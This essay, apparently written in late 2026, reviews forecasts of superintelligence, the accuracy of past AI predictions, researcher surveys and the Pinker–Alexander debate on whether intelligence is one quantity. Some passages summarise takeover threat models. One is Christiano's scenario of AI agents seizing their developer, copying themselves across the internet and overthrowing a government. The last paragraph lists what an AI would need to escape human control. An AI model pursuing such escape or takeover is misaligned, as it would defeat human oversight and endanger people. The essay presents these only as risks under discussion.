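For speed-ups of the size OpenAI's staff reported, the model predicts that AI's help with labour makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. Adding the effect of the extra experiments raises this to about 1.4 times, if the two effects multiply. That is well below METR's main estimate, but it happens to match the figure METR got when it included every developer's models. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI on labour to be somewhat larger than the survey suggests.

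Tadepalli's next piece of evidence is Google DeepMind, which he and many other observers had dismissed as a contender. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic would use their stronger internal models to pull further ahead. Google's Gemini 4 models then scored very well on tests, although the company's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. If help from AI decided who made the fastest progress, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is useful evidence against the idea that a lead can't be overcome, but weaker evidence about the speed of progress, because a company that is behind can learn from its rivals' products and Google has a great deal of computing power of its own. Tadepalli accepts that a gap between internal models probably remains.

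He also complains that people have changed their minds in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way since the report came out. He may be right, but that would be evidence about the readers more than about the acceleration.

### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR's figures concern AI that does AI research, while superintelligence would have to surpass people at everything. This objection would hold even if the figures were exactly right, because the report contains no evidence about how hard it would be to get from one to the other.

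The forecasters Tadepalli criticises work at the AI Futures Project and name the two stages separately. A *superhuman AI researcher* exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A *top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Tadepalli treats the second as superintelligence, though that term usually means AI that is far better than the experts, not just better.

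The forecasters' model treats the step from one to the other as just another milestone of AI research. An automated researcher would find the methods that today's AI lacks, including a way of learning from much less data. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, expects such limitations to "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerates. This is quite plausible for skills that an AI can practise on a computer, but less so for surgery, diplomacy or running a factory, where the necessary data may not exist until somebody collects it and it can take months to find out whether a decision was good.

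In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, simulates agents that look for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. Intelligence helps an agent choose a promising hypothesis, but the test takes just as long. An agent that always chose well still needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were fast, as on a computer.

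Luuk built the difference in by making the slow tests take 100 times as long, so the simulation can't show how many tests a real superintelligence would need, and a superintelligence might learn far more from each test than a person does. But the simulation illustrates why a superhuman AI researcher could arrive years before AI that surpasses doctors and engineers. Luuk accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

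### What the November forecasts predict

Several well-known forecasters published new predictions in November, mostly in response to METR. Headlines about "superintelligence in 2027" mixed up several different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
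| Daniel Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes control of its developer, then overthrows the US government | Plausible within 6 to 12 months |
| Ege Erdil | Software-only singularity | 10–20% over the next three years |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, present the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They calculate from METR's figures that AI progress is now about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. When they extended several trends, most gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to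 simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median date of February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from METR's estimate or from reports by Anthropic staff. Lifland and colleagues mostly revised their model after a measurement to which it had assigned less than a 4% probability, but the measurement could have been wrong instead. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for much less of the acceleration, their forecasts should shift back to later dates.

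Kokotajlo helped to write that update, so his forecast is not independent of it. He discussed it with Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo allowed that full automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029. Erdil put the chance of a software-only singularity at 10–20%. He means a feedback loop in which AI improves AI on a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. This is the case where r stays above 1 for a long time. Patel's summary uses a slightly different event, AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and says Erdil puts its chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. The dates 2027 and 2040 are for different events, so the two men do not disagree by 13 years.

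Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's AI safety institute, was describing a disaster as well as a capability. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario: a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of it, copies itself across the internet and eventually overthrows the government. Christiano stressed that the timing was highly uncertain. "Plausible within 6 to 12 months" is a warning that this could happen, not a prediction that it probably will.

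Even people who are very worried about AI doubt the earliest dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people now wrongly treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. That seems reasonable. AI is probably speeding up AI research already, which makes early superintelligence more likely than the older trends alone suggest. But nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much of the acceleration is due to AI, and there is little evidence about how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would master other kinds of work. Erdil shares many of these doubts, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance means governments need a workable plan.

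## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years deserve more trust if earlier AI forecasts were accurate. Sceptics correctly point out that famous researchers have been promising human-level machines since the 1960s. People who expect AGI soon reply, also correctly, that recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress.

### Promises from the 1960s and 1970s

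In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Both predictions appear on the website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026).

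I. J. Good was more careful than Simon. In his 1965 paper on an intelligence explosion, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. A forecaster who gives many events a 55% chance should be wrong about 45% of them. Simon gave no odds, so his miss counts against him more than Good's does against Good.

A forecast can also be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

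These men did not speak for AI researchers as a group, who have not always expected AGI soon. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the early 1970s. None of them expected human-level AI within five years, and only 1% chose ten. At a conference in 2006, 41% of those who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom warn, however, that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them.

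The failures justify starting with a low probability, but not zero. Researchers have tried to build AGI for the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not succeeded. Based on that fact alone, Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 10/(70 + 10 + 1), or about 12%, that they will succeed in the next ten years. This estimate is only a starting point because it ignores everything known about today's systems.

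### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Todd (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares the previous 18 months of progress with what different groups, and Todd himself, had expected. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

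Some of the forecasts come from a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Another comes from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast AI progress.

| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
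| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

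Todd's forecasts for the two tests were far too low even though he was more bullish than most. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given this kind of breakthrough a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the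 few who had predicted it, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The six rows of the table are not independent evidence. When a model gets better at mathematics and programming, test scores and the time horizon will both rise, and its developer will sell more coding agents. All the outcomes also come from one unusually fast period. Todd has shown that most people underestimated progress in that period, but this doesn't establish that they will underestimate it in the next one.

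### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. An AI system reached that score in July 2025, according to Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

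An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in every 43 tries, so one such miss can't prove that the superforecasters reasoned badly. Still, the result favours a forecast of 23% over theirs by a factor of ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did equally well overall on 38 questions that had known answers by mid-2025 and covered several threats besides AI.

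### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is probably the most admired forecast of recent AI. He wrote it in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, and described what he expected in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of its predictions and found 19 totally correct. The rest were partly right, ambiguous or wrong. The predictions were less accurate for later years: seven of nine were totally correct for 2022, but only seven of 16 for 2024.

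The grading was subjective, as the evaluation acknowledges, and a vague prediction is easier to mark correct than a precise one. Some of the precise predictions were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as Kokotajlo predicted, and that the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says he was describing a plausible future and was not confident that every detail would happen. A score of 19 out of 35 is impressive for that kind of exercise, but it would be poor for predictions he had called nearly certain.

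### What AI researchers expect

Individual forecasters may be unusual, so many people prefer to cite surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report two of the best known. In 2022 they received 738 replies from researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 they received 2,778 after expanding to six conferences and journals. They asked when certain kinds of machine would become possible:

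| Question | Date with a 50% chance, 2022 survey | Date with a 50% chance, 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 2060 | 2047 |
| When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers? | 2164 | 2116 |

These questions are nearly the same, because occupations consist of tasks. Yet the 2023 answers were 69 years apart. Both questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so they were not simply allowing for slow adoption. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. One possible reason is that the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles.

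A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents saw a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The others saw a number of years and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone by then. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Anyone who cites 2047 as the date experts expect is therefore choosing one of several very different answers.

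Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The predicted date for all tasks moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over about 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. But for 15 of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, the researchers later pushed their predicted dates further into the future, which suggests that they had at first overestimated how fast AI would progress on those tasks.

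Another survey asked a question that is easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is about the panel Todd joined. Its experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after a critic objected. The two numbers can differ widely, since someone who is 90% sure that progress will be moderate may still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

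### Researchers' views of the danger

The same surveys are the usual source for the claim that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. In 2023, respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better than people. The median respondent then gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. On more direct questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, between 41% and 51% gave more than 10%. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

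The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reports that over half of them put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more.

The surveys are strong evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, and that sceptics are wrong to call it a fringe view. Only 15% of those contacted in 2023 took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this objection well. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

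The forecasts are much weaker evidence that the true chance is near 5%. Training neural networks doesn't teach anyone to estimate the odds of an unprecedented event, and *FAQ* itself expresses doubt that the forecasts are highly reliable. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The two groups were equally accurate on short-term questions, which gives little reason to prefer either figure.

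### Choosing which forecasts to score

How accurate AI forecasts appear depends heavily on who selects them. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only predictions that have failed or are still open, so every settled entry is a failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the "loudest public predictions", and by September only one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true. Loud predictions are probably bolder than most, so their failure rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters.

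Counting hits and misses also treats a near miss like a complete failure. The ledger's misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Radiologists are still in short supply, but Claude had reached that share of code at Anthropic by September 2026, although Anthropic is only one company and an unusually keen user of AI.

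The successful forecasts we hear about are also a selected sample. Many people have written scenarios about AI, and Kokotajlo's became famous because it did well. With enough scenarios, one would probably have looked prescient by luck. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his forecasting because he and his colleagues published it after people had noticed his earlier success. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and Todd puts the later figure at 70–90%. The scenario was still too fast, but this is a good result for one that many people had considered absurd.

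Forecasters can reduce the problem by listing their predictions in advance and then scoring all of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) did this in August with ten predictions for the year. Faster progress had already falsified one, about whether a model could play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old.

### Dates that move

Some forecasters changed their views during 2026. Early in the year, the AI Futures Project found that progress was slower than in its scenario, but by November it had moved its dates earlier because of METR's findings about Anthropic. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed those findings but later argued against superintelligence in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that experts thought it might come that soon.

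Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, so these changes don't prove that the dates are worthless, though critics sometimes treat them as proof. A series of changes in the same direction is more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to say 2028 next month should say 2028 today. Todd's errors in 2025 were largely of this kind, and he says he had corrected the causes by the end of that year.

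Changes to a forecast in both directions are less suspicious, though large ones show how little evidence supports each date. A forecaster whose date can move by two years after one report should give a range at least two years wide. Finding out who updates well requires asking the same people repeatedly, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the panel Todd joined was set up to do this.

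### From benchmarks to AGI

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060. The nearest substitute is a forecaster's record on benchmarks and revenue. People who badly underestimated how fast models would improve at mathematics and programming should now expect AGI somewhat sooner than they did, though not by as much as their error. FrontierMath scores were more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast, but this doesn't mean that AI will be able to manage a hotel three years sooner.

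Forecasters have so far been more accurate about AI's economic effects than about its test scores. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though many of them greatly underestimated its test scores. Someone who had predicted every score perfectly, and concluded that the economy would be unrecognisable by late 2026, would have been wrong about the outcome most people care about.

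Revenue reflects practical value more closely, since customers pay only for what they find useful. But a company can double its revenue by selling the same coding agent to twice as many programmers, without making the agent more general.

Forecasts have been least accurate on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most for an intelligence explosion. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure for *AI 2027* mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The scenario's forecast for the speed-up in AI research had done far worse, with the actual speed-up at only 17% of the predicted level. By November, however, METR's report suggested that the same forecasters' estimates were now too low.

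Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, concedes that the people he affectionately calls crazy have predicted AI's capabilities better than many of their critics. He thinks a responsible sceptic should stop claiming that AI can't do things it is clearly on track to do. His remaining doubts are about speed and scale, including whether superintelligence would be as powerful and as evenly capable as its proponents expect.

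## Is intelligence one quantity that can pass the human level?

Williams's doubt that superintelligence would be evenly capable is a mild version of an older objection, that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning because intelligence is not one thing. People who worry about AI often treat this objection as a simple mistake. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has classified the kinds of scepticism about AI risk and compared them with scepticism about other scientific claims. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, has surveyed ways to correct misinformation about superintelligence. These catalogues make the arguments easier to find, but listing a view as an error doesn't refute it, and the objection that intelligence is not one thing is partly right.

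### Kelly's many dimensions

The best-known argument that intelligence is not one quantity is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*. He thinks intelligence is like a symphony, made up of many kinds of thinking that can each be strong or weak. He complains that people instead picture it like loudness, on a single scale with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and AI about to exceed them all. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has found a way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, so he considers it meaningless to call a machine smarter than humans.

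Kelly may be right about the octopus and the gorilla, but some comparisons don't need a single scale. Suppose a person and two AI systems get these scores out of 100:

| Skill | Person | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 95 | 90 |
| Programming | 55 | 90 | 85 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Planning over several weeks | 75 | 30 | 85 |

System B outscores the person on all four skills, so it comes out ahead however the skills are weighted. System A trails the person 64 to 65 on average if the skills count equally, but leads 70 to 64 if mathematics counts double. Economics from the Top Down's *Why ‘General Intelligence’ Doesn’t Exist* (2020) warns that how we define intelligence affects what we find. This applies to System A, but not to System B, which leads under any weighting. Superintelligence would be an extreme case of System B, so the term has a clear meaning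 even if intelligence has many dimensions.

Kelly also doubts that anyone could build such a system. He says engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. Machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs like these hold when resources are fixed. A household that spends more on its house has less left for its car, yet people with expensive houses usually have expensive cars too, because they have more money. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power may likewise have to give up some skill at one task to gain it at another. But the next model usually gets more computing power and better training methods, so it can improve at both. It may then outperform an older specialised system, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it found the FFmpeg flaw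 that specialised testing tools had missed. A general system can also run a specialised program, such as Stockfish for chess, instead of being good at the task itself.

### Pinker and Alexander, September to November 2026

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of AI doom scenarios since his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. For example, the same basketball tactic can be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that is trying to lose. Pinker expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

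On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, publicly challenged Pinker to a debate after some of Pinker's social media posts annoyed him. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs, apologised for any offence, and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered four of them on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). Pinker published a much longer response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), on 23 November. He opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

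Neither Alexander nor Pinker persuaded the other about intelligence. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard (Robbins, 2026), reports that Pinker was still describing intelligence in November as a mechanism, not an elixir. The scorecard gives Pinker the point, and its response to Alexander's fear of machines smarter than humans is "Smarter at what?"

Pinker's first argument in September was that pessimists treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" and extend it from animals to dull humans, to clever humans, and on to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly. He added that such a system could learn about the world only by observation and experiment, which bears on how much it could achieve.

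Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He argued that progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good argument for it stopping just below the human level, so at some point a model will pass people. He said he needed nothing more philosophical than this, though he also argued that mental abilities tend to correlate in people, animals and AI systems.

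He also brought up Pinker's old forecasts. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 gave the wrong total when one trophy was added to two already on a table. Pinker doubted that larger versions would stop making such blunders. GPT-4 answered the trophy question correctly, and by October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

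These misses count against Pinker's judgement of language models more than against his view of intelligence. He doubted the larger models mainly because he thought they lacked an internal model of the world. He also wrote at the time that an end to the blunders would not show that the models were approaching AGI.

### What a general factor is

Pinker accepts that mental abilities are correlated in people. Someone who knows more words than average will probably also be better than average at remembering strings of digits and solving visual puzzles. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a number called the general factor, or *g*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *IQ Tests, Human Intelligence, and Group Differences*, the intelligence researcher Richard Haier describes it as what virtually all tests of mental ability have in common.

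The simplest model treats each score as the sum of a general part and a specific part:

score on test i = aᵢ × g + eᵢ

Here g is the person's general level, aᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ covers everything else, including luck. If scores are standardised and the eᵢ terms are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their a values. Tests with values of 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.56.

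Pinker has said that a statistician can always extract one such component from a set of correlated scores. That is true, but the component's size depends on how strongly the scores are correlated. If ten tests all correlate at 0.4 with each other, the main component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would account for only 10%. The method doesn't guarantee a large general factor, so finding one is a real discovery about people.

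The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor (*g*) can appear in test scores without any general ability behind it. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 500 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 250, so their correlation will be about 0.5, although no general ability produces it. As a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests, accepting *g* may commit us only to the belief that different kinds of intelligence have common causes.

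A score can still be useful when it has many causes. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, compares *g* with the Glasgow Coma Scale, in which doctors add up scores for a patient's eye, speech and movement responses. The total predicts quite well who will recover, whether or not a single factor underlies all three responses.

Pinker mainly objects to extending *g* to machines. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), he defends it as a measure of differences between people but calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". In the pentathlon, better swimmers also tend to be better fencers and shooters, probably because they are fitter, but that correlation doesn't help anyone design a super-athlete. A motorboat is faster than any swimmer but can't fence. Pinker points out that by the 1970s simple programs could beat people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling digits,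 but could do very little else.

He is right about this. The general factor also leaves out whatever nearly everyone can do. Almost all adults can hold a conversation, so that ability has little effect on how they rank, but a machine may lack it completely. The writer Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments over *g* may have encouraged people to imagine one scale running from animals to machines. Human test scores can't support the idea of such a scale, whether or not it spread that way.

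### Do AI abilities rise together?

Alexander's other evidence comes from animals and from AI itself. Psychologists have found something like a general factor in rats. He also cites Reader, Hager and Laland, who compared 62 primate species and found that those with more reports of tool use also had more reports of new behaviour and of learning from others. At least among primates, this undermines Kelly's claim that no measure of general intelligence exists across species. But language models aren't built on the plan that primate brains largely share.

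The comparison between AI models is therefore more important. Alexander says that the models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and predicting political events, often without specific training in these extra skills. The pattern is real, but improvement over time would produce it even if the skills were unrelated. Phone cameras and phone batteries both got better between 2007 and 2020, although engineers improved them separately.

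Better evidence would be cases in which training for one skill improved another. Mythos's skill at hacking is one such case, though hacking is closely related to programming. Skills don't always improve together, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but became less useful in many ways, and he mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead.

So abilities have mostly risen together from one generation to the next, but at different rates. There will therefore be no single point at which AI exceeds human intelligence, which is a problem for Alexander's claim that it will do so "at some point". A model can improve at every skill each year and still pass people at some skills decades before others. Computers passed the world chess champion in 1997, but in November 2026 METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests they tried useful.

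### Is there a ceiling at the human level?

Kelly notes that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity have limits, and asks why humans can't already be at the maximum for intelligence. But a limit can be far above the human level. The speed of light, for example, is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

There are also good reasons to think human brains are not close to the limit of intelligence. Aaronson points out that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a shortage of energy all restricted the brain's size. Evolution also never selected people for skill at algebraic number theory. These points are stronger evidence than Alexander's observation that nobody knows where progress will stop, since that would also be true if the limit were just above human level.

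A post on the forum LessWrong, *the three ai pills*, argues that chips are still many orders of magnitude from their fundamental physical limits. It also estimates that intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying computing power by a fixed factor, such as ten. There would be no nearby ceiling, but the cost of computing could stop progress long before chips reached their physical limits.

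Some tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. Nobody can correctly predict fair coin tosses more than half the time on average, and even a perfect forecaster would sometimes be wrong about elections. The best humans may already be near the limit at some of these tasks. This is a reason to doubt that any system could be omniscient, but not a reason to expect the same limit in mathematics or programming.

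Aaronson uses a thought experiment, rather than a definition, to show that superintelligence is possible. A computer simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, 1,000 times faster than the original. In one year it produces all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a millennium at his peak. Other computers do the same for John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands more. Aaronson thinks these simulations would soon become the main intellectual force on Earth.

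Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. Einstein's solution to world conflict was a world government, and a faster Einstein would only have proposed it sooner. Pinker also argued that there are so many possible scientific theories that searching them 1,000 times faster would hardly help. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for knowing where to look. That seems right, and if brains are physical, it is enough to show that superhuman physicists are possible. Pinker's point about politics also holds, since speed alone would not turn a great physicist into a great statesman.

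### Mitchell's objection

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks our limits may be part of what makes us intelligent. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, she writes that pessimists imagine a machine with a person's flexibility and a computer's speed and precision, but no emotions, irrational biases or need for sleep. She suspects that this combination is impossible. People evolved to live in groups, and emotions and biases may be what allow us to be more than "narrow savants". She admits she can't prove this.

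Mitchell borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". A person's neurons carry out complicated calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill.

Early language models fitted this prediction surprisingly well. GPT-3 ran on chips that could do trillions of sums a second, yet it usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. Hofstadter had identified a real limit, but it did not last once developers let models use calculators and run their own programs. Other human weaknesses may be harder to separate from intelligence, and Mitchell's argument would be stronger if she said which ones and why.

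Even if Mitchell is right that emotions and biases are inseparable from intelligence, superintelligence could still exist. Aaronson's simulated Einstein would keep all his moods and prejudices and still do a thousand years of thinking in a year. Mitchell lists slowness of thought among human limits, but her reasons for thinking that those limits are inseparable from intelligence don't apply to speed. She also expected AGI to take many decades, if not centuries, which now looks much too confident. She argues that a truly intelligent machine would have enough common sense to restrain its own goals, but this is a claim about its motives, not its ability.

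The philosopher Tim Crane raises a related doubt in an interview, Arnold's *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026). In Arnold's summary, Crane argues that AI systems are just computers and that having a mind requires a single point of view, which they seem to lack. Crane may be right about minds, but Stockfish presumably has no point of view and still beats the best human players at chess.

### AlphaGo Zero

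The usual example of a machine passing the human level without slowing down is AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in 2017. It started with only the rules of the board game Go and learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. After three days it beat that version by 100 games to nil.

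The 36 hours cover only one training run, though. Researchers had been writing Go programs for decades, and they spent most of that time getting them to the level of a good amateur.

AlphaGo Zero also had advantages that are rare outside games. It knew the rules exactly, could simulate every move and always found out who had won. It played 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. Nobody can manage a hospital or negotiate a treaty millions of times to see what works.

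Mathematics is more like Go than most work is, because a proof checker can test every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis first ran to 17.4 million lines, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A program can check whether such a proof is valid and count its lines, but it cannot check whether a business plan is sensible.

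Language models can learn open-ended work by imitating people, without a computer to check the results. A model that has learned from millions of writers may know more than any of them, but imitation is a less reliable way to surpass the best humans than self-play. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that AI can pass people quickly where a computer can check the results, but weak evidence about how fast it will progress in management or diplomacy.

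Even in Go, a superhuman player can have a serious weakness. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program that learns in a similar way, in 14 of 15 games. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses.

### Superiority at what?

KataGo lost some games because of its blind spot, but not every weakness would stop an AI system from being dangerous. To escape human control, a system might have to hack into computers, persuade people, earn money and carry out a plan over several months. It could do all of this without being able to write good sonnets or knowing where squirrels hide acorns. It also wouldn't need perfect knowledge, which even a superintelligence would be far from having, and some dangerous plans would need less than superintelligence.

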